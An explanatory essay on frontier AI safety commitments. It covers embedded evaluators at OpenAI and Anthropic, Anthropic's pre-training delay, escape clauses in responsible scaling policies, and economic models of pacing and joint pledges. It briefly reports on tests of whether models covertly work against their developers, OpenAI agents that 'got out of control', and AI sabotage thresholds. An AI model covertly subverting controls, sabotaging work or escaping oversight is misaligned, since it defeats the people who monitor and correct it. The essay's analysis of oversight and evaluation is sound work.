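Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

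METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two agreeing on its scope.

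Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

The terms for Apollo and Transluce are the best documented, and the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

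| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Pre-approved researchers |
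| Limits on publishing | Redactions in narrow, fixed categories | Redactions of confidential material; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Redactions of non-public material; no results on internal-only models |
| Can it object in public? | Yes | Yes, by explaining how redactions affect its conclusions | Yes, if restrictions affected its conclusions |

The public may not be able to read Transluce's most important findings. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can report on that model only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full text. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

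Transluce had also settled the main dispute about these agreements before OpenAI's announcement. It wrote in a post dated 13 November that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and it had little reason to understate terms it had just agreed to.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate and gave each of them different terms.

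More fundamentally, Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first duty on Amodei's list. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had reason to resent the company, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

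OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models most relevant to key safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

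These replies are a reasonable defence of the agreements as a start, but they do not show that OpenAI kept Altman's promise, which was for employee-like access, not a path towards it. The agreements improve on the summer pilot, since Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly when restrictions have weakened their conclusions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, so this improvement may be due as much to the accord as to Anthropic's example.

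### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that his main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

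In the same essay, Amodei presented Anthropic's 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". The aim is to slow a loop in which each model helps build the next before people have had time to study it.

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. In the group's model, the six-week pre-training delay pushes them back by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Most of the progress still happens because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thought the actual effect would be slightly larger than the model's estimate.

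The 14-day rule did better in the same model. If it stayed in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on Anthropic keeping the rule, which it has so far called an experiment.

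Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the delay, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks can greatly affect sales if rivals are close behind, but make little difference to when dangerous systems arrive. A rival that copied the delay could therefore lose many sales for a small gain in safety, and it may do better to copy the waiting period.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale. Rivals had no public promise to match at the time, so the delay is weak evidence about how they respond to a commitment. It does show that one developer's restraint does not necessarily slow the others.

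### Can anyone check the delay?

Outsiders can't easily verify that Anthropic gave up six weeks. They would need to know that it had really planned to start in November, that it was otherwise ready, and that it has not started since. A company short of chips or behind on its data could describe an ordinary delay as a precaution. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but its announcement would have looked much the same if it had.

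Embedded evaluators could help confirm the delay. In September, Amodei had described them as the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. METR's team might be able to compare Anthropic's internal plans from the autumn with what the company did. But METR's assessment of 5 November does not confirm the delay, because it came out before Amodei's announcement and dealt with the speed of the company's research.

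Anthropic's share price can't replace this kind of check. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. But investors may have already known about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its share prospectus. If so, the price would have reflected it before 30 November, and the rise wouldn't show that investors thought the delay cost nothing. Rivals who read the prospectus could have known early too.

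A single day's price change also reflects everything investors learned or guessed that day. If the delay had lowered Anthropic's value by 3% while other news raised it by 19.5%, the shares would still have closed 15.9% higher. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, so there was little history to show how much its shares moved on a normal day.

Even if the announcement itself raised Anthropic's value, the delay could still reduce its sales. Investors might have expected the delay to reduce the risk of an expensive accident, or thought that Amodei's proposed law would hurt competitors more than Anthropic, and either benefit could outweigh lost sales. Whether the delay does reduce sales will depend on what rivals release in the first half of 2027.

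### OpenAI's statement on the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

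Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. They did not promise a delay or waiting period to match Anthropic's, name any action that would follow from the commitment, or give a date by which anyone could check it. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

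The substance of OpenAI's statement was probably not a reaction to Amodei's essay. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the statement builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, eight days before Amodei's. OpenAI may have chosen the day because of Amodei, but both companies were writing about the same problem that month and could have published on the same Monday by chance.

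OpenAI had taken one concrete step before the statement by publishing how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is, on average, about what text comes next. OpenAI considers it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ and regards the figures as commercially sensitive. Publishing them was itself a first move, and Mowshowitz called it an excellent sign.

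Altman and Brockman also recalled that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". That was about two months before Anthropic acted, so on pausing training, Anthropic could equally be called the follower. But OpenAI paused after its agents had got out of control, while Amodei described Anthropic's delay as a precaution. Neither company has said that the other's example influenced it.

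They also complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards. This claim serves OpenAI's interests because it makes the company's own caution look more generous. But if it is true, even a close rival with good reason to watch Anthropic cannot tell how much Anthropic is holding back.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have done less, as far as the public record shows. Of these three, only Google published a safety framework before promising one at Seoul.

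The leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI responded to Amodei's September promise with endorsements, and Berkowitz's account of the day did not mention Meta. All three companies later signed the White House accord, which includes independent evaluation. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI had promised an approach similar to Anthropic's, but mentioned Google, Meta and xAI only as signatories of the accord. Any of those three could still have been negotiating with evaluators without saying so, since OpenAI took 65 days to announce its own agreements.

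Neither Lotz nor WPXI reported a matching delay or waiting period from any of the three on 30 November. One day without such a report shows little. A developer already training its next model would have had to stop partway through to match Anthropic, and one between models could wait six weeks without anyone outside noticing.

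## What happens when a commitment depends on what rivals do?

A developer that doubts whether its rivals will follow can make its commitment depend on what they do. It can make a conditional commitment, promising to act once they do ("we will if you do"), or it can act now and include an escape clause, reserving the right to stop if they don't follow ("we will unless you do not").

The two commitments lead to different conduct only when a developer isn't sure what its rivals are doing. If it knew, then under either commitment it would hold to the stricter standard only when its rivals did.

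| What the developer knows about its rivals | Conditional commitment | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| They have comparable safeguards | Acts | Keeps acting |
| They do not | Does not act | May stop |
| It cannot tell | Does not act | Keeps acting |

The last row describes the usual situation, since companies keep their unreleased models and many of their security measures secret. Two developers with escape clauses will both keep to the stricter standard until one can point to a failure by the other, while two with conditional commitments may each wait for the other indefinitely.

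### Escape clauses from 2023 to 2025

In its original case for responsible scaling policies, METR recommended escape clauses because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Such a clause would let a developer continue scaling once it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

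Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that Anthropic’s policy had a clause about rivals’ actions from the start and that the company broadened it in the second version. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own clauses in 2025.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What the developer may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible |
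| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations in the field do not adopt similar protocols | Hold back from adopting its own | Nothing specific |
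| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

In all four cases the developer itself judges whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic's first clause would have been hard to invoke in response to an ordinary competitor, because a company that is merely less careful is not a "clearly bad actor". Any frontier developer with weaker safeguards could trigger the second clause.

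Google DeepMind's wording partly resembles a conditional commitment. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they do little for society if only one developer applies them. It could hold back on these safeguards without a rival first doing anything dangerous.

The 2024 clause was based on the assumption that Anthropic would add little risk once a rival had released an equally dangerous model. That may be true of one company, but several can use the same argument. Suppose the first unguarded model creates a 3% annual chance of a serious attack and each further one adds half a percentage point. Four more developers could each call their contribution small while together raising the risk from 3% to 5%.

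### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. The company dropped that language on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argued that the level of risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

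The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the industry as a whole.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, including filters, access controls and security measures | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
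| Helping expert teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require much stronger security |
| Sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily | Report on the systems' capabilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely |
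| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment, and publish findings for outside review | Make a strong argument that neither users, insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. The gap between what it expects to do and what it recommends is larger in the second and fourth rows, where the industry would probably need RAND Security Level 4. Williams and Freund describe this standard as protecting a model's weights from theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's earlier policy had reserved a similar standard for ASL-4. The company did not lower any existing protections.

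One security recommendation becomes easier to meet as more developers accept it. At the research-automation threshold, developers under a credible shared safety regime would not have to guard against one another stealing their model weights. The others would therefore need less security each time a developer joined, which gives them a reason to prefer committing together.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports, which it promised to publish every three to six months. In an appendix, it committed to aim to meet the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. According to Williams and Freund, it will also make a significant effort to match any one rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and the cost is comparable.

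Williams and Freund summarise the new approach as starting with a lower level of safeguards and adopting stronger ones only if other companies do or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. A developer four months ahead could spend three months on safety and still be first. But if leads are as short as Amodei says, they allow only a brief delay. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead, which requires guessing what its rivals have not released.

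In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, kept the division between company plans and industry recommendations but redefined the automation threshold. Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. METR's November estimate of a doubling covered well-specified tasks, so it would not by itself meet the second test. If Anthropic crossed the threshold, its own plan would require the security work and reporting in the table's last row, but not a pause.

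### Karnofsky's reasons and the critics' case

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He describes the change mainly as correcting design flaws.

The flaw Karnofsky stresses most is that the old policy set standards Anthropic could not meet in time. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next dangerous capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without halting development, potentially for years, or restricting it almost as severely. Staff who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have forced the company to stop. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed one, though he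 does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

He also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anybody. Developers may spend a long time unable to show either that risks are low or that they are high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that pausing in that position would look like crying wolf. Some companies close behind the frontier would also treat the pause as an opportunity, and a conditional commitment that depended on them joining would not take effect.

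Karnofsky attaches little importance to the competitor-dependent commitments in his own policy. A developer can rarely be sure what safeguards its rivals have or which models they use internally, so a strict rule could force it to take a burdensome step that nobody thinks is wise. He sees these commitments mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. In its original policy, the company had committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He agreed that the old policy was unworkable but thought Anthropic should still be held accountable for breaking it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund were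 less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because the escape clause had always made it conditional and partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

The escape clause let Anthropic cross a threshold only after a less careful rival had done so, and only if the added risk would be small, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross one first.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will lower their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which the company finds unacceptable risk but justifies deploying anyway would not draw the same reaction. They would have liked more unilateral promises, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals. But on balance, they would rather the company state its limits honestly than make a promise it would not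 keep.

The critics' strongest argument is about the change of default. Developers can see little of one another's safeguards, so starting from the looser standard matters even if both versions would lead to the same conduct if developers had perfect information. But the old promise was weaker than it appeared if Anthropic would have used the escape clause. Anthropic also still showed unilateral restraint after dropping the promise, when it delayed training in November, though the old policy might have required a pause of years instead of weeks.

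### How one commitment can start or end several

Conditional commitments can spread from one developer to the next. Suppose developer A commits regardless, B commits if at least one other developer has, and C commits if at least two others have. A commits first, then B, then C. Without A, B and C would both keep waiting, and neither would commit. If A stays in the industry but also waits for one other developer to commit first, none of the three commits.

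The number of developers that have committed can therefore be a poor guide to how willing the rest are. If five developers need to see zero, one, two, three and four others commit, respectively, before committing themselves, all five will do so in turn. If the second needs to see two others commit instead of one, only the first will commit, even though the other four are as willing as before.

With escape clauses, the process can also run in reverse. Suppose all three developers have committed. A will stay regardless, B will stay as long as one other does, and C will stay only if both others do. If C leaves for its own reasons, A and B remain. But B and C both depend on A's unconditional commitment. If new managers at A abandon it, C withdraws because only B is left, and B then withdraws because it is alone.

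The actual commitments could fail more easily than this. Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's 2025 clause both applied when any one frontier developer fell short. If A, B and C all had such clauses, a fourth developer that had never promised anything could release all three from their commitments at once.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall. If three developers' safeguards score 8 out of 10 and the fourth's score 3, the three would have to stay above 3 under this rule. Anthropic's clause had no such minimum. Both clauses allow a developer to relax its safeguards but don't require it to, so neither makes a collapse in standards automatic.

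### A pact with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a promise that takes effect only if both parties agree and that carries a penalty for breaking it. Two developers race for a prize of 10,000 that takes an average of 100 rounds of safe work to reach. In each round, a developer can work safely, at a cost of 1 and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a speed of 1.5. The two developers also share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. A developer that wins by working unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

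With a 50% chance of disaster, the model's formulas give the following average payoffs per round to the developer named in the left-hand column.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Works unsafely** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. With these speeds, when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the pair does better if both work safely, but safe work doesn't spread by itself. Below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones because they finish 1.5 times as fast. Above 78%, safe work prevails without any agreement.

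Han and colleagues let developers choose among five strategies.

| Strategy | Agrees to the pact? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe if the rival also agrees, otherwise unsafe; punishes a partner that cheats |
| Non-punisher | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |

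One simulation had 100 players who tended to copy those earning more and occasionally tried another strategy. Open risk-takers were most common when the chance of disaster was low, punishers when it was moderate, and independent safe developers when it was high.

Punishers do well because their commitment is conditional. When a punisher meets an open risk-taker, which refuses to sign a pact, both work unsafely and each gets 38.5, so the punisher avoids being left with 0.6. When two punishers meet, each gets 51, minus any small cost of making the agreement.

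Penalties deter cheats only if imposing them doesn't slow the punisher too much. In the model, a penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If imposing it cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7, the punisher is still faster than the cheat. Han and colleagues found that some cheats survive if imposing the penalty stops the punisher. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties, though weaker penalties led to less safety at intermediate risk.

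The paper's title refers to its comparison of a voluntary pact with punishing all unsafe work, including work by developers that never signed. When such punishment was effective and took little from the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking even where the two developers would have earned more together by taking risks. The voluntary pact avoided this because it didn't penalize developers that took risks openly without signing.

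But in the model, what is best depends only on the developers' own payoffs. A disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, and the public is left out. Unsafe work therefore counts as desirable at a 30% chance of disaster, which would be absurd for a technology that could help start a pandemic. The main analysis also covers only two developers at a time. The model's commitments are binding agreements, while a safety framework is a promise to the public that no competitor can enforce by slowing the developer down. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation, or a legal contract, could enforce commitments instead.

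### When pacing pays better than racing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two economists, model a danger that threatens both developers in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The paper was published on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold that neither firm controls rises at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good, and the hazard rate stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold.

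A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year. If both pace, staying exactly level with the safety threshold, each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β) a year, but there is no risk.

An income that starts at 1 a year, grows at a rate k and has a discount rate r is worth 1/(r − k) today. A constant hazard rate, λ, works like extra discounting because the income may stop. Starting level with the safety threshold, the two options are therefore worth:

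- pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β));
- racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The hazard therefore has to be at least as large as the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises during the race, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

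Suppose α − β = 0.2 and the safety threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development, so g = 0.5. The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% a year. The table uses a discount rate of r = 0.3 because r must be larger than α − β in the model.

| Effective hazard while racing | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 10 | 5 |
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 5 |
| 10% a year | 5 | 5 |
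| 15% a year | 4 | 5 |

A constant hazard of 10% a year means a 39% chance of disaster within five years. In this example, two firms that cared only about their own profits would prefer to race at any hazard below that 10% cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also considered the harm to society. Faster safety research would help too. At g = 0.8, the cutoff falls to 4%, because firms then give up little growth by keeping level with the threshold.

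### Why a better outcome for both may not happen

Two firms may both prefer pacing to racing and still race. Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by breaking away. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, this condition has the same cutoff as the condition that both firms prefer pacing, because each firm can see its rival's progress immediately and respond. One way to sustain pacing is for both firms to pace until either breaks away, and then race forever. This escape clause works as a threat when racing is itself a credible response.

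An escape clause that lets a firm race if its rival does can deter the rival from racing. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, with the other numbers as before, and the effective hazard is a constant 12%. Pacing together is worth 5 to each firm. A firm that breaks away gets about 4.5 if its rival immediately races too, so it would rather keep pacing. If the rival had committed to pacing unconditionally, breaking away would be worth about 5.9, and the firm would be tempted to race.

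In the earlier cascade, by contrast, the developer that set no conditions led the others to commit. A developer can go first and still make its commitment conditional by including an escape clause.

Racing together is also an equilibrium at 12%. If a firm expects its rival to race regardless, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 15%, by slowing down. If both slowed down, it would give up only 10%, because it would benefit from having a slower rival. Between 10% and 15%, both equilibria are therefore possible, and which one occurs may depend on what the firms expect of each other. Above 15%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

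A firm's promise to slow down when ahead depends on what its rival will do after catching up, so a lead does not necessarily solve the problem. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The slowdown makes the world safer for a while but gives away the lead. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the same slowdown by the leader would lead to lasting safety.

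If the leader starts far above the safety threshold, it continues to race even under the pacing strategy. Pausing would mean a long wait for safety to catch up, and its existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

### Seeing what rivals are doing

So far, we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag between developing a model internally and deploying it. The rival cannot see the model during this lag, so a firm could race in secret. With a lag of one year and g = 0.5, it would gain a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development before its rival could respond, and the rival could never close that gap.

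With the numbers used above and a hazard of 10.5% a year, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about six months. The limit rises to about 13 months at 11% and nearly two and a half years at 12%. At 15% or more, they can sustain pacing at any lag, and below 10% they cannot even if the lag is very short. A four-month lag, about as long as Anthropic held Mythos back from general release, would itself prevent pacing in this example only if the hazard were barely above 10%.

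Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. This would also help answer Karnofsky's objection that a developer can't know enough about its rivals to make strict promises about them. But evaluators at one company would not be enough, because each developer needs to know about the others.

In a June 2026 statement, Anthropic discussed a verified pause, in which developers would stop together and each would need some way to confirm that the others had stopped. Each developer's decision would depend on evidence of what rivals were doing, which is harder to obtain than a promise but also harder to fake. Somebody would have to inspect every participant's training runs and computing power, and the developers would have to agree on what counted as stopping.

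The common limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 would instead require developers to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI's published perplexity figures are one possible starting point. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigned to each word that actually came next. If the probabilities for four words were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. The model's predictions would be as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words.

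Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a common limit could be a perplexity below which no developer may go without stronger safeguards. To compare models fairly, developers would have to test them on the same text and count in the same units, because models divide text into pieces differently. Further training with rewards can make a model much better at a task without lowering its perplexity. A developer close to the limit would also have a reason to choose difficult test text to make its model look less capable than it was.

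## Do joint pledges and legal deadlines end the waiting?

Since 2023, governments have invited AI developers to sign the same pledge on the same day, and some have since passed laws with fixed deadlines. Developers can easily see which rivals have signed, although they can rarely see one another's safeguards. Joint pledges have brought in companies that had promised little on their own. But most of these pledges set no deadlines, and their terms can be weaker than what the most willing company has already promised.

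### Why a joint pledge is easier to sign

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that commits alone loses 3 a year, so committing is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will commit too. Suppose a government offers a pact that takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs gets 2 if its rival also signs and 0 if not. Refusing always brings 0, so signing is worthwhile however small the chance that the rival will sign.

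Both developers also have reason to sign the pact if free-riding is worth 3 a year, the change that turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A developer can't free-ride on a pact that its own refusal would cancel. But once both have signed, each is tempted to quietly ignore the promise, because keeping it yields 2 and ignoring it yields 3. Signing together removes the risk of promising first, but a developer still risks being the first to make the sacrifice the pact requires.

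The pledges AI companies have signed stay in force even if another company refuses to sign. A government can get an effect similar to that of a pledge conditional on everyone signing by telling each company beforehand who else will sign, but a company that stays out may still benefit from the others' restraint.

### Why decisions bunch before a deadline

Suppose a developer has promised to publish a framework by a certain day. Publishing has a one-time cost of 4 and brings the developer a private benefit of v a year, for example in customers or goodwill. At a discount rate of 10%, putting off a cost of 4 saves 0.4 a year. If v is above 0.4, the developer should publish at once. If v is below 0.4, it should wait until the last permitted day. No date in between is best for any developer, so those that wait all choose the same day, even if their costs and benefits are quite different.

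A deadline also needs a penalty for missing it. A developer with v = 0.3 values its framework at 3 in total, so it still loses 1 by publishing on the last day. It will publish only if missing the deadline would damage its reputation by more than 1. With v = 0.1, the damage would have to exceed 3. Under a modest penalty, one group of developers can therefore publish at the deadline while another never publishes, which is roughly how the Seoul signatories divided.

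A law with penalties should get more of that second group to act. It can also discourage early action, as in the war of attrition with a fixed end.

### The price of unanimity

A pact that sets one level of safeguards for all its members can set it no higher than the most reluctant member will accept. If three firms would accept safeguards of strength up to 8, 5 and 2, a pact that includes all three can require at most 2.

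| Members of the pact | Common level | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| The most willing firm alone | 8 | 8 |
| The two most willing firms | 5 | 10 |
| All three | 2 | 6 |

The third firm adds 2 by joining, but the other two each drop from 5 to 2, a total loss of 6. A unanimous pact would match the smaller one only if the third firm accepted a level of at least 3.3.

These totals assume that members do no more than the pact requires. If each firm treats the pact as a minimum and goes up to the highest level it would accept, the three together provide 15. A pact with two tiers, 2 for everybody and 5 for the two more willing firms, provides 12. Much of what is lost by requiring unanimity therefore comes from insisting on a single level, or from firms treating the minimum as enough.

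Adding up the strengths is also the wrong measure for some dangers. In Varian's least-effort case, the public's safety depends on the least careful firm. If a firm left out of the pact has no safeguards, the lowest strength is 0 under the pact of two and 2 under the pact of three. Leaving out a reluctant developer makes more sense for sharing the cost of safety tests than for containing a capability that any one company could release.

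A weak text doesn't guarantee unanimity either, because weakening it to win over one reluctant party can lose another that wanted a stronger one. At the Paris summit of February 2025, about 60 countries signed a closing statement that Olson called vague in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*. The United States refused to sign, and its vice president complained at the summit about excessive regulation. The United Kingdom also refused, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

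### Five rounds of signatures

Apart from Seoul, governments have sought promises from groups of developers on at least five occasions.

| Pledge or request | First to sign or answer | Joined later | Dated deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. 26 July 2024: Apple | None |
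| UK request for safety policies | October 2023: companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | – | A written policy before the summit of 1 November 2023 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | By 1 August 2025: more than two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter | Meta refused, and no later signature is publicly known | Tied to legal duties that began on 2 August 2025 |
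| White House accord | 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | No other company known by 3 December | None at first; dates added on 3 December |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026: companies including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Three more governments by the next day, but not Google or Meta | None |

The White House commitments of 2023 covered security tests before release, protection of model weights, and public reports on what models can and cannot do. Researchers later scored how well each signatory had kept its commitments, and the scores varied widely.

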